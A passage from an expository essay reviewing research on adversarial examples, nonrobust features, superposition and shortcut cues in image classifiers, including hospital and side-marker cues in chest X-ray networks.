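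The gains may be smaller in practice. Mouton and colleagues note that they didn't train the ordinary networks on blurred or noisy images. Doing so might have narrowed the gap. They also altered the images artificially, so the results don't show how the networks would perform on scans from another hospital. Adversarial training may also affect more than a network's use of nonrobust features, so these features may not account for the whole difference.

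### When the patterns mislead the network

Nonrobust features can also cause a network to misclassify an unaltered photograph. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by comparing ordinary CNNs with adversarially trained versions on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. With moderate adversarial training, the robust network was right and the ordinary one wrong on 4.3–5.0% of the photographs. For ResNet-50, this was 2,140 photographs, but the reverse happened on 5,002, so the ordinary network was still more accurate overall.

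Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2,140 errors to fine-detail patterns that they call natural jammers. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of these photographs correctly. On the 5,002 photographs that only the ordinary network had classified correctly, stronger filtering reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. Fine detail therefore seems to help the network classify some photographs and cause it to misclassify others.

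Researchers also combined the fine detail of a misclassified photograph with the coarser content of one that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the original wrong label in only 0.17% of these combinations. The fine detail misled the network only together with the rest of the original photograph, so researchers could not cut out and describe a single misleading pattern.

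Small changes also altered which photographs were affected. After Zhang and colleagues trimmed 2% from the edges, 738 of the 2,140 affected photographs were no longer affected, but 873 others were. Networks of different designs also failed on mostly different photographs. When Zhang and colleagues compared two designs, typically less than 15% of the photographs affected in at least one were affected in both.

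The figure of 4–5% probably overstates how often nonrobust features cause errors. Even two ordinary networks trained separately disagree about some photographs. Zhang and colleagues also selected photographs that the ordinary network had misclassified, so a change to a borderline image could only improve the network's score. Filtering corrected about a third of the errors, or roughly 1.4% of all the photographs, and some of those corrections may have been due to chance. Still, the results show that a network can misclassify an ordinary photograph because of detail that a person would ignore.

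### When a few pixels are enough

People may also fail to see why a network gives an answer even when the pixels it uses are unaltered. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the smallest part of an image that a CNN could still classify confidently. Starting with the full image, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence. They then kept just enough of the last remaining pixels to keep that confidence above a chosen level.

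On CIFAR-10 images, the networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 out of 1,024, to give their original answer with at least 99% confidence. These pixels look like scattered coloured dots. Four people who saw 5% of the pixels in each of 100 images named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for full images.

Inception v3, a later version of InceptionV1, needed about 9% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the borders and outside the object. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for traffic lights they were in the sky. Some of these patterns are surprising but easy to understand, such as the link between bamboo and pandas, while patterns of scattered pixels are harder to make sense of.

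Carter and colleagues tested these sets of pixels only with the other pixels blank, so the sets guarantee much less than the sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues studied. A mostly blank image is also very unlike a photograph, so the network may not rely on the same pixels when it classifies the whole image.

To check whether the selected pixels carried real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on those pixels alone. An 18-layer network trained and tested on the selected 5% of pixels was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 95.2% for full images. With a random 5% of pixels, it was right only 51.3% of the time. They concluded that the selected pixels contained genuine statistical patterns in the data.

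This evidence is weaker than it looks. The first network had selected which pixels to keep in both the training and the test images, and the selection depended on the class it had predicted. The positions of the dots could therefore have revealed the predicted class, much as a hole cut in paper can reveal a shape. The results for a 20-layer network are consistent with this. New networks trained on the dots were right 92.49% of the time, and the network that had selected the dots was right 92.48% of the time on the same images.

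Other networks trained on full images also classified the dots poorly. One 18-layer network classified its own selections with 94.8% accuracy, but a separately trained network of the same design classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. An explanation of one network's decision may therefore not apply to another, even if both have the same design and give the same answer.

An adversarially trained network also gave confident answers based on a few meaningless pixels. So a network can stop relying on patterns that tiny changes can reverse and still rely on patterns that people don't recognise.

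### Are people completely insensitive to these patterns?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations designed for CNNs also affect people. Their 38 volunteers saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations influenced their choices more than the same perturbations turned upside down. But each pixel value could change by 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice, and the perturbations might have worked by hiding important parts of the picture.

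In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used much smaller changes and gave people unlimited time. In one experiment, volunteers saw two copies of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class. They might have to say which of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Other questions about the same pair were about the second class, so always choosing the more distorted picture wouldn't have worked.

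When each value could change by at most 2, people chose the picture that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation, so people do respond to these patterns, but only barely. People also found perturbations made with a transformer more convincing than those made with a CNN, perhaps because the transformer's changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

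Researchers disagree about how well people can guess the label a network gives to obviously strange images, such as patterns that look like television static. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people's guesses reliably matched the network's labels. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found weak agreement, which they attributed to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial clues. When they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

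Some nonrobust features may be fragments of things that people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some small patterns that seem meaningless alone are closely tied to familiar features, while others are unrelated artefacts of the dataset. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that recognisable features occur in perturbations even when the attack is not designed to produce them. If such fragments are common, people may be able to explain more of what networks use than the appearance of the perturbations suggests.

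People respond much more strongly to perturbations made with adversarially trained networks than to those made with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed volunteers each perturbed photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose from nine kinds of animal. With the largest perturbations, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the researchers designed the perturbations to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

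Spread evenly over the image, the largest of these perturbations would change each pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, ten times the amount the networks were trained to resist. The experiment shows that robust networks use features that matter to people, but it does not show that they process images as people do.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images that two robust networks classified differently. One network might classify an image as a lion and the other as a race car, and volunteers had to choose between the two. Each of the four networks used to make the images matched the volunteers' choices about half the time. We can learn little from this about how closely the networks match people, because every choice matched one network and not the other, so the average across networks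 had to be close to 50%.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. These networks agreed with people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were designed to be contentious, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

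## Are the invisible patterns in the data, or made by the network?

The relabelling experiment showed that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help a network recognise ordinary photographs, but not where those patterns come from. They may be regularities in the images, such as a faint texture common to photographs of ships, which any sensitive enough instrument could detect. They may instead be by-products of how a network stores what it has learned.

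The two views imply different kinds of opacity. If the patterns are regularities in images, the problem would be nonintuitiveness, because researchers could isolate one, write it as a formula and confirm that it correlates with ships, yet not know why. If the patterns are by-products of how the network stores information, each may be the sum of thousands of small effects from features that make sense individually, such as fur and wheels. The problem would then be inscrutability, because the effects are so numerous and depend on one another.

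In their pure forms, the two views also predict different experimental results:

| Question | If the patterns are in the data | If they come from packing features together |
|---|---|---|
| Do attacks on one network fool another trained on the same images? | Usually, because both learn the same regularities | Only if both pack their features in similar ways |
| Can a new network learn to recognise real objects from perturbations? | Yes | Only if its features are packed similarly |
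| Would a network with room for every feature still be vulnerable? | Yes | No |
| Can attacks succeed if the data contain no fragile patterns? | No | Yes |

### Attacks that fool only one network

An ordinary attack may add real traces of the target class. For example, a perturbation that makes the network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that such visible features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in one version of the relabelling experiment.

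Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to construct perturbations without any such traces. The method uses ten extra networks, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. If f is the network under attack and f₁ to f₁₀ are the others, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

L(f, x + δ, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class).

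The first term is small when the attacked network gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the second is small when the other ten networks still give the right one.

Nakkiran tested the method on CIFAR-10 pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary attacks fooled the original network 99.6% of the time and made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer 52.1% of the time. The new attacks fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, but the newly trained one only 0.8% of the time.

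Other networks learned nothing useful from these perturbations either. Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed target for each class. A network trained on ordinary perturbations classified 23.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on the new ones. The second network had learned from the visible objects and their wrong labels.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when nothing in the data requires it. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise in each pixel, and one in ten had the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule can tell them apart even after an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer CNN on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough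 to reverse the network's classification of almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising mislabelled images.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features. Their main claim was that some do come from them, so fixing the bugs in a network would not make it robust. They added that Nakkiran's attacks support a link between fooling other networks and containing useful features, since other networks learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to fool them.

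Nakkiran's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that every robust feature has a nonrobust counterpart that gives the same value on every image in the data. Suppose all the photographs have whole-number pixel values. A function could measure furriness when every value is a whole number and return the opposite when any value is not. It would predict "cat" as well as furriness does, but even a tiny fractional change to a pixel would reverse its output. This function meets the formal definition of a useful nonrobust feature, but nobody would say that photographs of cats contain this pattern. Meeting the definition is therefore not enough to show that a pattern is in the data. The relabelling experiment is better evidence because it concerns features that networks actually learn.

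### Sorting attacks with retrained copies

Jennifer Crawford and colleagues built on Nakkiran's method in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They wanted to measure how far an attack relies on patterns that other networks also use. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies with the same design and data but different starting weights. They then calculated

JSΔ = JS(F(x), F(x + δ)) / ρ.

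F is the average output of the copies, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. ρ is the average distance between the copies' outputs for an unaltered image from the original class and one from the target class. If an attack makes the network label a cat as a ship, a score of 1 means the copies' outputs change as much as they would between a real cat and a real ship. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly change. Crawford and colleagues call low-scoring attacks adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular network.

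They tested this distinction by flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recolouring the attacked images. The networks had been trained on images altered in the same ways, which encourages them to use patterns that survive such changes. After ordinary attacks, the networks still gave 95.1% of the altered images the attacker's wrong label. With attacks built by Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept that label, and 85.7% returned to the correct one.

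These percentages describe how the two kinds of attack behave, not how common they are, because Crawford and colleagues made the second kind on purpose. To measure how often bugs arise in ordinary attacks, they counted the successful attacks that scored below 0.10. They did this for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

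| Largest change to a pixel value (0–255) | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploit bugs, while stronger ones almost always affect the copies too. Sharpness-aware training greatly reduced the share of bugs, but the average change needed to move the patterns common to the copies stayed at about 3 on the scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training raised it to about 13. A remedy can reduce one weakness without changing the other, which is good evidence that they are different.

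Crawford and colleagues expect attacks to fall on a continuous range between the two kinds, so any cut-off, such as 0.10, is a matter of choice. The measure cannot show whether a shared pattern is in the images, because copies with the same design and training data might develop the same by-products. Conversely, it would count a real regularity as a bug if only the attacked network had learned it.

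Another experiment by Crawford and colleagues supports their conclusion that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they altered training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network relies on, then trained a new network on them normally. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8, the new network was right on 2.0% of test images, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. About 90% of the successful attacks also had a clear effect on the copies, so they did not look like bugs. The new network had apparently found fragile patterns even in images meant to contain few of them.

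### How small overlaps add up

Gorton and Lewis trace adversarial examples to superposition, in which features share neurons. These features normally interfere only slightly because few are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them on purpose.

Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker increases the strength of each by 0.02. Each feature adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the target's apparent strength. Together they add 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which could be as much as the target would add if it were present.

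Random noise, by contrast, would mostly cancel itself out, because about half its effects would be positive and half negative. The total would typically be only about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03. A network can learn a negative bias that removes such small amounts. A bias of −0.1, followed by a ReLU, would remove the 0.03 but only reduce the attacker's signal from 1 to 0.9. The attacker can also repeat the process in the next layer, using the features falsely activated in this one.

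This is much the same arithmetic as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where an attacker pushed 3,000 weak inputs in one direction. Every input in that model was correlated with the label, whereas in the superposition account the 1,000 features may be connected to the target only because the network stores them in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is why perturbations look like noise to people.

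They tested the idea on a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x holds the strengths of the 100 features, h holds the activity of the 20 units, and x′ is the network's attempt to reconstruct x. Because superposition is useful only when features are usually inactive, Gorton and Lewis could control it by changing how often features were active. They trained 30 such networks, reducing the chance that a feature was active from 100% to 10%.

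Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip where the network arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. In one comparison, features interfered with one another about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. In this toy setting, superposition and robustness affect each other.

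The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis had already found that sparse autoencoders rebuild the activity of robust ResNet18 networks more accurately than that of less robust ones. They also found that, in the last group of layers, an average of 126 autoencoder features were active for clean images and 351 for images altered by a strong attack that adjusts the pixels in many steps. A cruder, one-step attack raised the average only to 128, so altering the pixels does not always activate many more features. The larger increase is consistent with an attack that works through many overlapping features, but it may also occur because autoencoders describe unusual images poorly.

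Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody knows how to control superposition in a real network. They could make ResNet18 more robust and look for signs of less superposition, but they could not reduce superposition and see whether robustness improved. They therefore cannot say how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes, although they take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause.

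They also interpret the relabelling experiment differently. In their view, a perturbation towards "ship" combines small activations of many features that are useful for other purposes and that interfere with the ship features. It contains no separate ship pattern. A new network trained on these images would learn to associate the combination with ships.

This explains how the new network could learn the wrong labels, but not why it would then recognise real ships. It would do so only if photographs of ships produced a similar combination in the new network. We would not expect this if the two networks packed their features in unrelated ways. Gorton and Lewis give this interpretation in one sentence and did not test it.

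### Why different networks might pack features alike

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) investigates when networks arrange their features in similar ways. It uses an artificial task in which every input number is evidence for one class and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so researchers can calculate the right answer even after an attack. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than there are classes, so the classes must share units.

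The most effective attack depends on how the class directions are arranged. Suppose the narrow layer has two units and represents "cat" by the direction (1, 0), "dog" by (0, 1) and "car" by (0.71, 0.71). The best attack for turning a cat into a dog changes the evidence for each class in proportion to wᵢ · (w_dog − w_cat), where wᵢ is the direction for that class. This product is −1 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for car.

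If a second network represents "car" by (0.71, −0.71), the value for car becomes −1.41. The attack should then reduce the evidence for cars even more than the evidence for cats, although the picture has nothing to do with cars. Both networks fit three classes into two units, but they have different weaknesses. In the experiments, attacks found by a standard method closely matched the formula's predictions.

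Stevinson and colleagues then varied how often different inputs were active together. Features that often occur together would interfere most, so training tends to arrange them in ways that limit the interference. The more strongly the inputs were correlated, the fewer good arrangements there were, and the more alike separately trained networks became:

| Correlations in the training data | Attacks that also fooled another network |
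|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Inputs correlated in pairs | 33% |
| Inputs correlated across all classes | 98% |

An attack can therefore fool several networks even when it exploits only the way they pack their features. This makes an attack's success on other networks weaker evidence that the pattern it exploits is in the data, and the same doubt applies to Crawford and colleagues' measure. The data still matter under superposition, because correlations in the data led the networks to pack their features alike.

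When the artificial network had as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Image classifiers responded differently. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a layer of two to ten units just before the class scores in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In a vision transformer with a narrow layer, an attack that changed the predicted class from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between classes. ResNet-50 showed the same general pattern. The correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.80 with two units and 0.33 with ten.

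Widening the layer in the transformer from two units to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite this result to show that vulnerability is not just due to a lack of capacity. It is also evidence against superposition in that layer being the main cause, since removing most of the overlap left most of the vulnerability. Earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, may still pack many features together. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that vulnerability requires it.

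### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that it classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network is confident enough.

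They then estimate how many dimensions the set has, or roughly how many independent ways its images can vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the amount of variation in direction j. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, d is 9/3 = 3. If the amounts are 100, 1 and 1, d is only about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. Their second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours. It underestimates dimension when there are too few samples.

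A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so no set of such images can have more than 3,072 dimensions.

| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | About 10 | About 20 |
| Images an ordinary CNN confidently accepts | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks confidently accept | About 250 | About 150 |

The paper's main illustration compares 3,060 dimensions for the network with about 20 for natural photographs. Those figures come from different measures, but the gap is large on either one. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs.

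Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains why adversarial examples are so easy to find, since a set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every image. In a simplified model with D possible dimensions, the dimensions that a d-dimensional set does not cover add an average of (D − d)/6 to a random image's squared distance from the set. For D = 3,072, this is about 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. They compared 18 networks and found, as they had predicted, that the more robust ones tended to have lower-dimensional sets. Samples looked like recognisable animals only for a few of the lowest-dimensional classes, such as one network's deer class, which had a participation ratio of 80.

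The high dimension may describe the vulnerability more than explain it. Random noise varies in every direction, so a set of noise images has a participation ratio close to the maximum. If slight adjustments to these images are enough to make a network classify them as cats, the adjusted images will have nearly the same ratio. A robust network requires larger adjustments, which leave less of the original noise. The method therefore builds in some link between robustness and dimension.

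Comparing the network's set with natural photographs is not quite fair to the network, either, because a collection of natural photographs does not include all the images in which people would recognise a cat, such as drawings or visibly noisy photographs. Still, people would not confidently see a cat in the network's noise images.

Nonrobust features alone could explain why robust networks have lower-dimensional sets, although Salvatore and colleagues disagree. A network that stopped relying on these fragile patterns would need larger changes before it classified an image with high confidence, which could itself lower the measured dimension. Salvatore and colleagues' results show how far the set of images a network classifies as cats extends beyond real cats, but not whether the extra directions contain information about real photographs.

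### Patterns that instruments create

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that artefacts are a third possibility, besides patterns in the data and meaningless noise. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. The Doppler effect is an example. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a listener who did not know about the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed. Weather forecasters understand the effect and use it to measure speed.

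Buckner's closest parallel to a neural network is the Fourier series, which approximates a signal by adding smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly, the approximation overshoots just beside the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot is not part of the signal, but it reliably shows where the jump is. A network's nonrobust features might likewise be products of its processing and still carry information about the image.

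Some patterns that people cannot see are real. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, whereas people usually have three, so these animals can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that people miss. Buckner therefore leaves open whether a given nonrobust feature is an artefact or a regularity that human vision cannot pick up. The term "artefact" is hard to define, because an effect that spoils one measurement may be useful in another.

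To find out, Buckner recommends sorting nonrobust features into types and learning which network designs produce each one. Goh (2019) had begun this sorting in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. One of Goh's types combines many weak features into a useful one, like the average in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Another mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Buckner suggests the first type might be worth keeping, while the second could be an unwanted artefact, because the robust part would predict at least as well alone.

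Researchers can also compare different methods, since a pattern that appears with many designs is less likely to be an artefact of one. Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary photographs that mislead a standard network but not a robust one, and asked whether the cause lies in the image. The proportion of photographs affected was fairly stable, at 3.6% to 5.3% in ten comparisons using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. But trimming 2% from the edges, which left the content of the pictures the same, changed which photographs were affected. This suggests an interaction between image and network, which is what the term "artefact" describes.

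Stevinson and colleagues' experiments show that networks trained on the same correlated data can share by-products, so agreement between networks is not independent confirmation that a pattern is in the data. People are a more independent check because they learned to see in other ways. Small perturbations slightly influence people's choices, which suggests that at least some of the patterns are not peculiar to artificial networks.

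### Do the accounts exclude one another?

Each mechanism can make a network vulnerable without the other. The linear rule in Tsipras and colleagues' model packs no features together, but small changes reverse its answer because it relies on weak regularities in the data. Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task has no fragile regularities, but networks become vulnerable when they pack the classes into too few units. In Nakkiran's example of black and white squares, neither mechanism is present, and the network becomes vulnerable by memorising mislabelled images. None of these is therefore the sole cause of adversarial examples.

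The relabelling experiment also shows that ordinary perturbations are not only quirks of one network, since a new network could not have learned to recognise real objects from such quirks. Superposition could explain the result only if the networks shared an arrangement of features that was related to the images.

The accounts can then describe different stages of the same process. A faint texture might be more common in photographs of ships, and a network might detect it through small contributions from many overlapping features. The texture would be in the data, but the way the network stores it would determine which tiny changes reverse the answer. The pattern would be inscrutable because a person would have to trace many small contributions to find it. It would also be nonintuitive if the person still couldn't say why the texture goes with ships.

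Researchers still disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness by what happens to a feature when the image changes. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions used for the decision. If they are right, storing features with less overlap could make networks robust without giving up useful patterns. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a robust network must give up some of these patterns and will often be less accurate. To decide between these views, researchers would need to reduce superposition throughout a real CNN without changing its training data, and measure how much of its vulnerability remains.

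## When a network uses a strange cue, should it be trusted?

The faint patterns behind adversarial perturbations are hard to judge because people can barely see them. Networks also use unexpected cues that people can name, or at least show to exist. Some of these cues are sound, while others are accidents of how people collected the images. Either kind can produce a good score on test images from the same source as the training images.

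### Texture and shape

People recognise objects mainly by shape, and researchers long assumed that CNNs do too. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four CNNs classified the same images.

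| Viewer | Answers that followed shape | Answers that followed texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard for people and networks alike.

Texture is only mildly strange as a cue. People can see why wrinkled grey skin would help a network identify elephants, so Selbst and Barocas would call the cue unintuitive rather than nonintuitive. Texture is also useful for classification. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels still included the right class in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

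Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch network's score fell to 10.0% on these images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture conflicted, up from 22% when trained on the original photographs. It was also more accurate on images with most kinds of damage, though not blurring.

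In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the original experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The texture images also contained colour and fragments of shape. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which matters because CNNs add up evidence from the whole image. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

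In their own experiment, they suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs and their altered versions. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

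| Viewer | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on pictures and text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. By their own measures, though, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shape may have seemed more important partly because they removed more of it.

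Comparing viewers within a column is fairer. Weakening texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20% and people's by only 2%, so the network did rely on texture more than people do. Both studies indicate that the convolutional design does not determine which cue a network uses, since different training made the same ResNet-50 use different cues.

The best cue also depends on the subject. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images from three fields and found that it relied most on shape in everyday photographs and most on texture in aerial and satellite images. In most of the medical collections, removing colour greatly reduced performance. These differences make sense, because a field of crops has no characteristic outline and doctors use colour to read tissue slides. Forcing every network to rely on shape because people do could make some networks worse, so resemblance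 to human vision is a poor test of whether to trust a cue.

### Marks of the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from Indiana.

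They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had the following results:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
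| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH than on those from either hospital alone. In the combined set, most X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and most without it come from the NIH, so knowing the hospital helps a lot in predicting pneumonia. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

CNNs can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do this classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images correctly. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least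 95% certainty.

This showed that a network could use the hospital as a cue, but not that the pneumonia network did. To find out, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every group, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
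|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more accurately a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but they did no better on patients from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed little else.

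The cue's clearest effect was to make a network look better than it was. Whether it also did harm in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The AUC of 0.641, for example, has a margin of error of about 0.09. The network trained on the original mixture also did at least as well in Indiana as the networks each trained at one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A CNN correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai came from the wards, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, or the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

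### COVID-19 and the side marker

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one collection and other patients from a different one, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation with 408 COVID-19 images from a collection compiled from scientific publications and websites, and the rest from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

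The researchers considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had no visible signs in their lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only cases where a radiologist had noted such signs.

The researchers then altered the suspected cues. When they swapped the side markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. In another uninfected patient's image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual examples, so they show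 that a marker can determine the network's answer, but not how often it does.

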